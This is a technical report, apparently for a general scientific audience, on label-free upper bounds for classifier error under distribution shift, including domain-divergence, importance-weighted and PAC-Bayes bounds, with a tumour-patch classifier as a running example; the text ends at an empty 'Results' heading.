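# Label-free bounds on classifier error under distribution shift: how often they hold and how tight they are

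## What a label-free error bound promises and how it is scored

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Developers usually estimate how often it errs by running it on labelled examples kept out of training, but the estimate applies to new cases only if they resemble the old ones. When they don't, the problem is called distribution shift. It arises, for example, when a hospital buys a model built on another hospital's patients, or when a model trained on satellite images from 2010 is applied to images of cities from 2017. Labels for the new cases would show how well the classifier does on them, but labelling takes experts' time, and the labels are often unavailable when someone must decide whether to use the model. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have therefore tried to compute an upper limit on the classifier's error, called a label-free error bound, from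 labelled data from the old population and unlabelled data from the new one.

### A tumour classifier at a new hospital

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten data sets with shifts from real applications. In one of them, each input is a patch of 96 by 96 pixels from a microscope slide of lymph-node tissue, taken from a patient whose breast cancer may have spread. The label records whether the patch contains tumour. The slides come from five Dutch hospitals. Three supply the training data, and the other two represent new hospitals that would use the classifier. Laboratories stain their slides differently, and earlier work cited in *WILDS* points to staining as the main source of variation between hospitals.

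The shift between hospitals greatly increases the error. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*, Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) report an accuracy of 0.966 (3.4% error) on fresh patches from the training hospitals, against 0.787 (21.3% error) and 0.673 (32.7% error) at the two held-out hospitals.

The three training hospitals are the *source*, the distribution that supplied the labelled data. A new hospital is the *target*, the shifted distribution where the classifier will be used and labels are missing. The *target error* is the share of target cases that the classifier gets wrong.

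Without shift, a bound is easy to compute. Suppose the developers test the classifier on 10,000 source patches and find 3.4% errors. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) for n test cases. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 1.5 points, so the true source error is below 4.9% with probability at least 99%. (Patches from the same slide are not independent, so a bound that accounted for this would be somewhat higher.) This bound does not apply to the two new hospitals, where the classifier's error was 16 and 28 points above it.

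A label-free bound has to do better than this with no target labels. Write *h* for the classifier and *B* for the number that a method computes from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. The promise is

Pr[ target error of *h* ≤ *B* ] ≥ 1 − δ

for every target that satisfies some stated assumption. The failure probability δ covers bad luck in drawing the samples and nothing else. If the assumption fails at a new hospital, the theorem does not apply there, however small δ was. So a bound with δ = 0.01 does not give 99% confidence about that hospital unless one is already sure of the assumption.

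Unlike a bound, an *estimate* of target error is a best guess, as likely as not to be too low. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, stress this difference because optimism about a deployed model can be harmful, and an estimate that is accurate on average doesn't show when it is inaccurate.

### Why unlabelled target data cannot bound the error alone

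Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give a simple example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 in the right half of that interval and 0 in the left. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 in the left half and 0 in the right. A transformation then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Many adaptation methods deliberately look for a representation like this, in which the two populations look alike. Both sets of inputs now fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no comparison of inputs can tell them apart. But the source label is 1 above one half, and the target label is 1 below it. Any classifier that works on the transformed inputs is therefore wrong about each point in exactly one of the two populations, so its two error rates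 sum to 1, and a classifier with no source error has a target error of 100%.

If the target label is instead 1 for inputs above one half, as in the source, the same classifier has a target error of 0%. The labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs are unchanged.

Any rule that turns such data into a bound receives the same data in both versions of the example, so it returns the same number in both, or the same distribution of numbers if the rule is randomized. For the bound to hold with probability at least 1 − δ when the classifier's error is 100%, the rule must return 1 with at least that probability. It therefore returns 1 just as often when the classifier is perfect.

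A larger sample does not solve this problem. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) describes a two-dimensional case in which no amount of labelled source data and unlabelled target data can tell a learner whether to rely on the horizontal or the vertical coordinate, because the two possible targets differ only in their labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for prediction sets, even with unlimited target inputs, because the extra inputs give more information about the inputs but do not determine their labels.

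The example shows that ruling out reversed tumour labels is an assumption about labels, even though no hospital has its labels reversed. Rosenfeld and Garg stress that nobody chooses the true labelling to make the classifier fail, and that if somebody did, test accuracies of exactly 0% would turn up in practice. But they also call bounding error under shift "fundamentally impossible without assumptions".

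Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that the source distribution and the target inputs determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if the assumptions allow just one possible relation between inputs and labels in the target. A bound can rest on weaker assumptions. It needs only a set of admissible labellings, and its value is the highest error the classifier would have under any labelling in that set. Methods for computing bounds differ mainly in which labellings they admit. A method that admits nearly every labelling gives a bound near 100%, while one that admits very few gives a tight bound but may well exclude the true labelling.

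### Covariate shift and overlap

The most common restriction is a pair of assumptions, which Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, state side by side. Under *covariate shift* the inputs change in distribution while the probability of each label given the input stays the same. *Overlap* means that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. In symbols, with S for source and T for target:

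P_T(y | x) = P_S(y | x), and P_T(x) > 0 implies P_S(x) > 0.

Neither covariate shift nor overlap is enough alone, as the example from Zhao and colleagues shows. Before the transformation, covariate shift holds because a single rule labels both populations correctly (1 between −1/2 and 3/2, otherwise 0). But no target input ever occurs in the source, so the source labels do not determine the rule on target inputs. After the transformation, overlap is perfect, but the labelling differs between source and target, so covariate shift does not hold.

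Under both assumptions, the source distribution and the target inputs determine the target error. It equals the average error over source cases, with each case weighted by its importance weight, which is how many times more likely its input is in the target than in the source.

For the tumour classifier, covariate shift seems a reasonable assumption if the annotators apply one standard to all five hospitals. Overlap is more doubtful. If a new hospital's stain produces colours that never appear in the training slides, overlap fails for the raw pixels, though it might hold for a coarser description of the tissue. The data can provide evidence about overlap, at least in principle, because overlap concerns only the inputs. Covariate shift cannot be verified statistically, as Breitholtz and Johansson point out, because a check would need the missing labels.

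Covariate shift and label shift are both reasonable assumptions, but choosing the wrong one can change the error estimate considerably. Under *label shift*, the classes change in frequency while the inputs within each class keep their distribution. Garg and colleagues use a mixture of two bell curves to show that the same observed data imply different target errors under the two assumptions. To illustrate the size of the difference with invented figures, suppose that half the source patches contain tumour, that 90% of tumour patches and 30% of normal ones stain dark, and that the classifier calls every dark patch a tumour. Its source error is 20%. At the new hospital, 84% of patches are dark.

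- Under covariate shift a quarter of the dark patches are still normal and one pale patch in eight is still a tumour, which gives a target error of 0.84 × 0.25 + 0.16 × 0.125 = 23%.
- Under label shift the surplus of dark patches means that 90% of target patches contain tumour, which gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 12%.

So the classifier has become either worse or better at the new hospital, and the unlabelled patches fit both accounts equally well.

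### Scoring a bound against the truth

Researchers test a bound on a data set that has target labels. They compute the bound without the labels, then use the labels to measure the true target error. The bound is *valid* on that shift if the true error does not exceed it, and *violated* if it does. The *gap* is the bound minus the true error, and a bound is *tight* if its gap is small and positive.

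*Bound coverage* is the share of shifts on which the bound was valid, and the violation rate is the share on which it was not. Work on prediction sets uses "coverage" for the share of cases whose true label falls inside the set. This report calls that *set coverage*, and a method can do well on one and badly on the other. The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap, ignoring its sign. The *average shortfall when violated* is how far the number fell below the true error, averaged over the violated shifts only. Rosenfeld and Garg report the same quantity as average overestimation of accuracy.

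The table applies these scores to three made-up methods on five made-up shifts. Method B is an estimate, scored as if it were a bound.

| Invented shift | True target error | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 90% | 5% | 14% |
| 2 | 10% | 92% | 9% | 21% |
| 3 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 30% |
| 4 | 30% | 97% | 27% | 41% |
| 5 | 48% | 99% | 40% | 46% |
| **Bound coverage** | | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
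| **Mean absolute error** | | 72.6 points | 2.8 points | 9.2 points |
| **Average shortfall when violated** | | none | 3.25 points | 2 points |

Method A's bound always holds but isn't useful, since a developer could get the same coverage by reporting 100% every time. Han and colleagues give a similar example of a prediction set that contains every label, which is always right but gives little guidance. Method B has a much lower mean absolute error, but if its estimates are used as upper bounds, the true error exceeds them on four out of five shifts, by the most on the worst shift. Rosenfeld and Garg found a similar pattern in published estimates, which are accurate on average but fall further below the true error as that error grows.

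Adding 8 points to each of Method B's figures would make the method valid on all five shifts, with a mean absolute error of 5.6 points, lower than Method C's. But finding out that 8 points is enough requires the target labels, and a sixth shift might need 15.

These scores have two limits. First, the "true" target error is itself estimated from a test sample. Some of the shifts that Rosenfeld and Garg tested contain as few as 68 test images. At an error rate of 30%, an estimate from that many images has a standard error of 5.6 points, so a bound 3 points below the measured error may still be above the actual error. Second, a small δ is hard to check. If a bound's assumption held on every shift, its violation rate should settle at or below δ, but ruling out a violation rate of 1% or more at the usual 95% level takes 299 independent shifts without a violation. Thirty shifts without a violation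 are compatible with a rate of nearly 10%.

### Three grades of vacuity

A bound at or above 1 excludes no possible error rate, which is the plain sense of *vacuous* and the one Breitholtz and Johansson use. A bound below 1 can still be too loose to exclude any error rate that matters.

Guessing at random among *k* classes gives an error rate of 1 − 1/*k*, which is 50% for tumour against normal, 90% for ten classes and 98.4% for 62. A classifier whose error bound is above this rate may do no better than chance. With 62 classes the rate is close to 100%, so the comparison with guessing is useful mainly when there are few classes.

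Comparing the bound with the error of always predicting the most common class is a stricter test. That error equals the combined frequency of the other classes. If 5% of patches contain tumour, a program that labels every patch "normal" has an error of 5%. A bound of 20% is then well below both 100% and the 50% error of guessing, but it cannot show that the classifier beats a rule that never finds a tumour.

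This last comparison requires the class frequencies in the target, which depend on the missing labels. They therefore have to come from an outside source, such as a cancer registry, or from an assumption. They also depend on the sampling method. The labelled patches in the WILDS tumour data are half tumour by design, whereas Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, drew their nearly three million unlabelled patches at random from the slides. The guessing line and the most-common-class line are both 50% on the balanced set, but on the random patches the most-common-class line depends on the frequency of tumour.

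The classifier's error also changes with the proportion of tumour patches. A classifier that misses 20% of tumour patches and raises a false alarm on 2% of normal ones has an error rate of 11% on a balanced set, but only 2.9% on a set with 5% tumour patches. A researcher who computed a bound on the random pool and checked it against the balanced labels would be comparing two different populations.

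### The image benchmarks

Much of the evidence on how tight these bounds are comes from eleven image data sets that Rosenfeld and Garg assembled for their disagreement bound, which is computed by training a second classifier to disagree with the first on the target data. A shift is *natural* if the source and target data differ because of where or when they were collected, such as at another hospital or in a later year, and *constructed* if researchers created the difference by distorting images or pairing dissimilar collections.

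| Data set | Source | Shifted targets | What changes | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (WILDS) | Hospitals 1–3 | Hospital 4; hospital 5 | Staining, patients, image capture | Natural |
| FMoW (WILDS) | Satellite images, 2002–13 | 2013–16; 2016–18 | Buildings and land use over time | Natural |
| BREEDS, four data sets | Some subclasses of each ImageNet class | Other subclasses; a re-collected ImageNet; both together | Which objects stand for a class; how the images were gathered | Constructed; natural; both |
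| CIFAR-10 | Original small photographs | A re-collected version; frost, pixelation, saturation | Collection process; image quality | Natural for the first, otherwise constructed |
| CIFAR-100 | Original small photographs | Fog, motion blur, contrast, spatter | Image quality | Constructed |
| Office-Home | Product pictures | Art, clip art, real photographs | Style of picture | Constructed |
| DomainNet | Real photographs | Paintings, sketches, clip art | Style of picture | Constructed |
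| VisDA | Synthetic renderings | Two sets of real images | Rendering against photograph | Constructed |

BREEDS is built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs arranged in a hierarchy of classes. It uses the hierarchy to train and test a classifier on different subclasses of the same class. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from terriers and then be tested on hounds. The four BREEDS data sets (Entity-13, Entity-30, Living-17 and Non-living-26) use different parts and levels of the hierarchy.

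The task in FMoW is to classify images into 62 building or land-use categories. Koh and colleagues report an accuracy of 55.3% on test images from the Americas and 32.8% on those from Africa, which has far fewer images in the data set. The target error is an average over all regions, so a bound can be valid for FMoW as a whole while the error in Africa is well above it.

The list contains 32 pairs in which the target differs from the source, but they are not independent trials, since twelve come from BREEDS. Most of the shifts are wholly or partly constructed. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to constructed shifts need not transfer to natural ones, and cite a method that helped on a standard image data set but consistently hurt on satellite images. The same caution applies to bounds, because showing that an assumption about labels holds under fog and pixelation does not show that it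 holds for tissue stained at a new hospital.

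## Bounds built on a distance between training and deployment inputs

A classifier that does well on the source should also do well on the target if the two sets of inputs are similar enough. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2007) turned this intuition into a bound for two-class problems. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gave the version that many later bounds build on. Both versions contain a term that depends on the missing target labels, so neither gives a label-free bound unless someone assumes a value for that term.

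### The four terms

Let *H* be a class of classifiers, such as all neural networks of a given design, and let *h* be the one in use. The 2010 bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every *h* in *H*:

target error of *h* ≤ source error of *h* + ½ *d* + 4√((2*V* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m*) + λ

Here *d* is a distance between *m* unlabelled source inputs and *m* unlabelled target inputs. The square root is a margin for sampling error. It depends on the VC dimension *V*, a measure of how flexible *H* is, defined as the largest number of inputs that classifiers in *H* can label in every possible way. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in *H* achieves.

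The proof is short. Let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves λ.

- On a target input, *h* can be wrong only if *h*\* is wrong or the two disagree. So the target error of *h* is at most the target error of *h*\* plus the rate at which they disagree on the target.
- Nobody knows *h*\*, so nobody can measure that rate. But it exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most the largest such change for any two classifiers in *H*, and ½ *d* measures this largest change.
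- On a source input, *h* and *h*\* can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up gives the source error of *h*, ½ *d*, and the two errors of *h*\*, which sum to λ.

The bound allows the labelling rule to change between hospitals, which the covariate shift assumption rules out. It only requires that some classifier in *H* does well under both rules.

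### Measuring distance with classifiers

The obvious distance between two populations is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of inputs. Ben-David and colleagues rejected it in 2010 because finite samples cannot estimate it accurately for arbitrary distributions. It also counts differences that no classifier in *H* could react to. The *H-divergence* looks only at sets that some classifier in *H* picks out as class 1:

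d_H(S, T) = 2 · max over *h* in *H* of | P_S(*h*(x) = 1) − P_T(*h*(x) = 1) |

Computing the distance on two samples of equal size means labeling the source inputs 0 and the target inputs 1, then finding the classifier in *H* that tells them apart with the lowest error *e*. The distance is 2(1 − 2*e*), which ranges from 0, when the best classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when it separates the samples perfectly.

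The bound itself needs the *HΔH-divergence*, which uses pairs of classifiers and looks at the inputs on which they disagree:

d_HΔH(S, T) = 2 · max over *h*, *h*′ in *H* of | P_S(*h* ≠ *h*′) − P_T(*h* ≠ *h*′) |

The maximum over all pairs covers the pair in the proof, *h* and the unknown *h*\*, but it also covers pairs that don't include the classifier in use.

Suppose that the new hospital's stain is recognisable in every patch, and that *H* contains both a network that detects tumours and a second network that gives the same answers on the old stains but the opposite answers on the new one. The two never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so ½ *d* is 1. The bound is then vacuous for every classifier in *H*, even one that labels every patch at every hospital correctly.

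The example from Zhao and colleagues has the same problem. Source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and target inputs lie between 1 and 2. Let *H* be all rules that assign label 1 inside some interval. One of these rules is right everywhere, so its source error and λ are both 0. But a rule whose interval covers all the target inputs and none of the source inputs disagrees on every target input, and on no source input, with a rule whose interval covers neither population. The bound is therefore at least 1, even for the rule that is right everywhere.

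A smaller class reduces the distance but tends to increase λ. Zhao and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, a class with only the two constant classifiers gives a distance of 0 between any two populations. But if tumour and normal patches are equally common at every hospital, each constant classifier is wrong half the time in both populations, so λ is 1.

### The term that needs target labels

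Estimating λ requires estimating the target error of *h*\* without relying on the source. Ben-David and colleagues observed in 2010 that anyone with enough labelled target data to do that would not need to adapt a source classifier. They therefore describe their bound as relative to the error of the best joint classifier.

Ben-David and colleagues treat λ as negligible in one of their applications, where a program classifies product reviews as positive or negative and the target is a different product category. Words of praise are mostly the same for books and kitchenware, so one classifier could plausibly handle both. In the 2007 paper, they acknowledged that one can construct cases where a simple rule fits the source labels and fails on the target, but they believed that "such examples do not occur for realistic domain adaptation problems" if the class is rich enough.

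Zhao and colleagues show how adaptation can break this assumption. In their example, aligning the two populations reduces the distance from its maximum to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1. A developer without target labels can measure only the first change. If the developer leaves λ out, the remaining terms sum to nearly zero, even though the classifier is wrong on every target input.

Sicilia, Atwell and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayesian Domain Adaptation Bounds for Multiclass Learners*, used target labels to check the assumption on image and text data. They trained one model on source and target together and measured its errors on held-out data, which gives an upper limit on λ. These limits varied widely and many were large, but λ itself may have been smaller, because training may have missed a better joint classifier. They then computed a second version of λ, the lowest joint error on the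 observed samples, and it was very often close to 0. A network flexible enough to memorise both samples has a low joint error on them regardless of how the labels are related, so this second result is only limited evidence for the assumption.

### How much data the sampling margins require

The 2007 bound includes the error on *m* labelled source examples plus a margin of √((4/*m*)(*V* ln(2e*m*/*V*) + ln(4/δ))). With a VC dimension *V* of 10,000, 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, this margin is about 1.5. The bound therefore exceeds 1 and is vacuous, even if the classifier makes no errors on those examples, the populations are identical and λ is 0. About 184,000 examples would reduce the margin to 1, and about 184 million would reduce it to 0.05.

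A VC dimension of 10,000 is modest for a neural network. Breitholtz and Johansson cite a result showing that the VC dimension of common network designs grows at least in proportion to the product of the number of parameters, the number of layers and a logarithmic factor.

This margin is large because it must hold for every classifier in *H* at once, including one fitted to the same source examples. Testing a single classifier on held-out source examples replaces it with the margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which is one or two percentage points.

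But the distance also needs a margin, and a held-out sample doesn't help with this one because the distance is a maximum over the whole class. In the 2010 bound, this margin is 7.9 for a VC dimension of 10,000 and 60,000 unlabelled inputs from each population. Reducing it to 1 would take about 5.2 million inputs from each, more than all the unlabelled patches in the WILDS tumour data. If a class is flexible enough to fit any labelling of the pooled samples, it can also separate two samples from the same hospital, so the measured distance is at its maximum even when there is no shift.

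The margin is smaller for simple classifiers. A linear classifier on 200 features has a VC dimension of 201, and with 500,000 independent inputs from each population, the margin on the 2007 distance is about 0.3.

### Why an approximate maximum is not enough

Computing the distance exactly requires finding the classifier in *H* that best separates source from target. Ben-David and colleagues note that for linear classifiers, even approximating the lowest achievable error is computationally intractable in general. They therefore trained a linear classifier by the usual method of minimising a smooth substitute for the error, and used that classifier's error to estimate the distance.

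Any classifier found this way gives a distance at or below the true maximum. Suppose the best classifier in *H* separates old from new patches with 10% error, but training finds one with 20% error. The true H-divergence is 1.6, but the estimate is 1.2. The bound uses half the divergence, so it comes out 20 percentage points too low, and nobody can tell how large the shortfall is because the 10% is unknown. The 2007 paper states that the approximation does not give a valid upper bound on target error.

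In their 2010 experiments, Ben-David and colleagues estimated the distance with single classifiers instead of pairs. This lowers the estimate a second time, because the H-divergence is a lower bound on the HΔH-divergence. Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement bound needs only one critic, trained against the classifier in use, but it also depends on how close training comes to the maximum.

An approximate distance can still help to compare shifts. In a study of more than 12,000 models, Sicilia and colleagues approximated the HΔH-divergence for networks with more than two classes and compared it with the difference between source and target error. The rank correlation was 0.54 over all data, where 1 would mean that the distance ordered the shifts perfectly. It was 0.70 on text labelled for how sentences relate, 0.15 on digits and −0.05 on product reviews. A version that fixes one of the divergence's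 two classifiers as the model in use reached 0.58 overall, but only 0.14 on the object images. A statistic designed to detect shift reached 0.29.

Ben-David and colleagues made similarly modest use of their bound in 2010, using an approximation of it to decide how heavily to weight some labelled target reviews in training. The weights that made this approximation small also gave low test error, but they said they had far too little data for the bound's numerical value to be meaningful.

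### Other distances and what they assume

The *discrepancy distance* replaces the rate of disagreement between two classifiers with the average of any chosen loss, so it also applies to regression. For classification error it equals half the HΔH-divergence. Its usual bound replaces λ with the target error of the best target classifier and the rate at which that classifier disagrees with the best source classifier on source inputs. Both have to be assumed small, because finding the best target classifier requires target labels. Computing the distance still requires a search over pairs of classifiers.

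*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is the largest difference between a function's average on the source inputs and its average on the target inputs, over all functions in a fixed family of smooth functions. A formula gives its value directly from the two samples, so there is no need to search over classifiers. The *Wasserstein distance* is the smallest average distance one must move the source inputs to make their distribution match the target distribution.

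MMD and the Wasserstein distance can each bound target error without λ under two assumptions. The first is covariate shift, which makes the classifier's chance of error at a given input the same in both populations. The second is that this chance varies smoothly with the input. For MMD, the chance of error as a function of the input must belong to the smooth family. For the Wasserstein distance, it must change by at most a known amount *L* per unit of distance between inputs, and the bound is the source error plus *L* times the Wasserstein distance.

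The smoothness assumption is hard to satisfy when a classifier outputs a class instead of a probability. If every patch has one definite label, the error at each patch is either 0 or 1 and jumps between them at the classifier's decision boundary, so no finite *L* satisfies the assumption. Using a smoothed loss that is never below the error avoids this problem but makes the bound looser.

The Wasserstein distance is also hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the usual sample estimate is too high, and that in *k* dimensions the excess shrinks only in inverse proportion to the *k*-th root of the sample size. With 20 features, halving the excess takes about a million times as much data. Overestimating the distance makes an upper bound on error looser, which is at least the safe direction.

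In practice, most MMD and Wasserstein bounds still include λ. Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 bounds published between 2007 and 2021 and recorded whether each contains terms that cannot be estimated from observed data and whether it is tractable for neural networks. Their results, grouped by type of distance, are as follows.

| Distance | Bounds | With terms that data cannot estimate | Tractable |
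|---|---|---|---|
| H-divergence and HΔH-divergence | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Discrepancy distance and variants | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| MMD and related distances | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Wasserstein | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Based on the ratio of target to source density | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Other | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **22** | **9** |

None of the 25 papers computed the whole of its own bound. Some computed parts, generally for simpler models than neural networks.

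Only two bounds in the survey are both estimable and tractable. One, from 2012, uses a distance related to MMD, but its margin for sampling error depends on a measure of the hypothesis class's size that is intractable for neural networks. The other, from 2016, uses the density ratio and assumes covariate shift and overlap.

### Published values next to true error

Since no surveyed paper computed its whole bound, none could print one next to the true error on a natural shift. The 2007 paper comes closest. Ben-David and colleagues used a program that tags words with their grammatical role, trained on financial news and applied to biomedical abstracts. They compared three ways of representing the words: the original three million features, 200 random combinations of them, and 200 combinations chosen by a method that links words used similarly in the two kinds of text. The table gives their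 figures, with a column for the sum of the two terms they measured. (The 2007 bound adds the whole distance, not half of it.)

| Representation | Training loss | Approximate distance | Sum | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 1.799 | 0.253 |
| Random combinations | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.477 | 0.561 |
| Linked words | 0.070 | 0.211 | 0.281 | 0.216 |

The first sum is vacuous, the second is about 8 points below the true error, and the third is about 7 points above it. These sums are not bounds, because they leave out λ and the sampling margins and use distances approximated from below. They also use the training loss in place of the error rate, and the true error covers all grammatical tags, although the theorem is for two classes. Adding the 0.3 margin on the distance would raise the second sum above the true error. For the original features, that margin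 alone would be about 36.

An earlier bound by Zhao and colleagues replaced λ with the average difference between the source and target labelling rules. The source rule is undefined for target inputs that fall outside the source, and Chen and Xia could compute this bound only on synthetic data whose rules they knew. Their own bound instead matches each source input with nearby target inputs and compares the labels of the matched pairs.

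One plot compares the bound with test error for 120 families of enzymes. A network trained on 60 other families predicted how much heat each enzyme tolerates. The overall trend was just above the line where bound and error are equal, but the trend does not show how many families fell below that line. The bound was looser on PACS, a set of object images in different styles. The method compares labels from both populations, so a hospital that has no labels cannot use it. The plotted values include no margin for sampling error.

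Breitholtz and Johansson did compute an MMD bound without target labels, alongside bounds based on importance weights, on digits and chest X-rays.

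## Importance-weighting bounds, computed on digits and chest X-rays

Under covariate shift and overlap, the target error equals the source error with each case multiplied by its importance weight. Importance-weighted bounds use this equality, so they contain no distance term and no λ. They only have to account for sampling error, which large weights magnify.

### Why weighted source error equals target error

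Let err(x, y) be 1 if the classifier is wrong about input x with label y, and 0 if it is right. The target error is the average of err over target cases:

target error = Σ P_T(x) · P_T(y | x) · err(x, y)

Under covariate shift, P_S(y | x) can replace P_T(y | x). Under overlap, P_S(x) is above 0 wherever P_T(x) is, so one can multiply and divide by it. With the importance weight w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x), the sum becomes

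target error = Σ P_S(x) · P_S(y | x) · w(x) · err(x, y)

The right-hand side is an average over source cases, and a labelled source sample can estimate it.

In the invented staining example, dark patches make up 60% of the source and 84% of the target, so each has a weight of 0.84/0.60 = 1.4. Pale patches each have a weight of 0.16/0.40 = 0.4. The classifier is wrong on 25% of dark patches and 12.5% of pale ones, so the weighted source error is 0.6 × 1.4 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.125 = 23%, which equals the target error under covariate shift.

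Without overlap, the weighted error leaves out part of the target. If 30% of target patches have a colour that never occurs in the source, the true weights average 0.7 instead of 1, and the weighted error can be up to 30 percentage points too low.

If the classifier is fixed and the weights are known exactly, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound directly. The product w · err lies between 0 and the largest weight, β, so the margin is β times as wide as for the unweighted error. With 10,000 held-out source cases and δ = 0.01, a largest weight of 11 widens the margin from 1.5 to 16.7 percentage points.

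### PAC-Bayes bounds and priors learned from part of the sample

That margin requires labelled cases that were not used in training. A PAC-Bayes bound can be computed on the same cases used to train the classifier, but it applies to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. The classifier draws a network at random from this distribution for each prediction, and the bound limits its average error.

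The developer first fixes a *prior* π, a distribution over the network's parameters that does not depend on the m examples used to compute the bound. Training then produces a second distribution, the *posterior* ρ. For any γ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, the version that Breitholtz and Johansson use holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

average source error ≤ (1/γ) · (average error on the *m* examples) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)*m*)

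KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. Breitholtz and Johansson use normal distributions with the same spread σ for the prior and posterior, each centred on the network's parameters at a different stage of training. KL is then the squared distance between the centres divided by 2σ².

This penalty grows quickly as the centres move apart. If each of a million parameters moves by 0.01, the centres are 10 apart. With σ = 0.03, γ = 0.5 and 172,000 examples, the penalty is about 0.65 at that distance, compared with 0.0065 when the centres are 1 apart. A larger σ would also reduce the penalty, but networks drawn from a wider distribution usually make more mistakes.

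A prior chosen without data lies far from any trained network, so the penalty alone can make the bound vacuous. A *data-dependent prior* starts closer. Breitholtz and Johansson compute one as follows:

1. Set aside a random share α of the source sample, for example 30%.
2. Train the network on that share for one epoch (one pass through it), and centre the prior on the resulting parameters.
3. Continue training from there on the whole source sample for up to five epochs, and centre the posterior on the new parameters.
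4. Compute the bound on the other 70%.

The bound stays valid because the prior depends only on the first 30%. The posterior may depend on everything.

If training stopped at the prior, KL would be 0 and the procedure would just test a partly trained network on held-out data. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) similarly says that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, the approach becomes equivalent to a train-test split, only more complicated. It also says that even without shift, the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks are significantly weaker than those from such a split.

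### How the largest weight enters

The PAC-Bayes theorem requires a loss between 0 and 1, but a weighted error can be as high as β. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore divide the weighted loss by β, apply the theorem, and multiply both sides by β again. The weighted error returns to its original scale, while the penalty ends up β times as large:

average target error ≤ (1/γ) · (weighted error on the *m* examples) + β · (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ)) / (2γ(1 − γ)*m*)

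A penalty of 0.05 would be tolerable without shift, but it becomes 0.55 when the largest weight is 11, even if only a few source cases have that weight.

### The four bounds

Breitholtz and Johansson compared this importance-weighted bound with three others, all in PAC-Bayes form. Two of them come from earlier work and rely on an identity for two-class tasks. Two networks disagree on a case exactly when one of them is wrong, so

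average error = ½ · (disagreement rate) + (joint error)

where the joint error is how often two randomly drawn networks are both wrong. Unlabelled target data suffice to measure the disagreement rate, which leaves only the joint error to bound.

| Bound | How it accounts for the shift | What β multiplies | Target labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Change in the disagreement rate, plus the change in joint error | Nothing | Yes, for the change in joint error |
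| Multiplicative | Disagreement rate on the target, plus β times the joint error on the source | Joint error and penalty | No |
| Importance-weighted | A separate weight for each source case | Penalty | No |
| MMD | Maximum mean discrepancy between source and target images | Nothing | No |

With three or more classes, two networks can both be wrong and still disagree, so the identity fails. Sicilia and colleagues point out that this is why the earlier PAC-Bayes bounds do not extend to multiclass tasks. Their own multiclass bound still includes a version of λ. The importance-weighted bound does not use the identity and works for any number of classes.

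### Two tasks with a largest weight of 11

Both tasks mix two image collections so that covariate shift and overlap hold by design.

In the digit task, the network must tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The images come from MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits, and MNIST-M, which blends the same digits with patches of photographs. The source contains 1/12 of the MNIST-M zeros and 11/12 of the MNIST zeros. The MNIST-M share rises by 1/12 with each digit, up to 10/12 for nines. The target contains all the remaining images. MNIST-M zeros have the largest weight because they are 11 times as common in the target (11/12) as in the source (1/12). MNIST zeros have the smallest weight, 1/11.

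For the X-ray task, Breitholtz and Johansson combined a random 20% of the ChestX-ray14 collection with another collection, CheXpert, to make a source of 246,072 images. The other 80% of ChestX-ray14, 89,696 images, is the target. The network must recognise X-rays labelled "No Finding". ChestX-ray14 images make up the whole target but only 22,424 images, or 9.1%, of the source, so each has a weight of 1/0.091 ≈ 11. CheXpert images don't occur in the target, so each has a weight of 0.

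These weights make the X-ray test much easier than the problem faced by a hospital without labels. Every CheXpert image gets a weight of 0, so the weighted source error is the error on the remaining 22,424 labelled images, which come from the same collection as the target. A developer who had those images could keep them out of training and test the classifier on them directly, with a Hoeffding margin of about one percentage point at δ = 0.01. The experiment still shows how much looseness the PAC-Bayes penalty adds, but the bound it tests effectively had target labels.

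### Results

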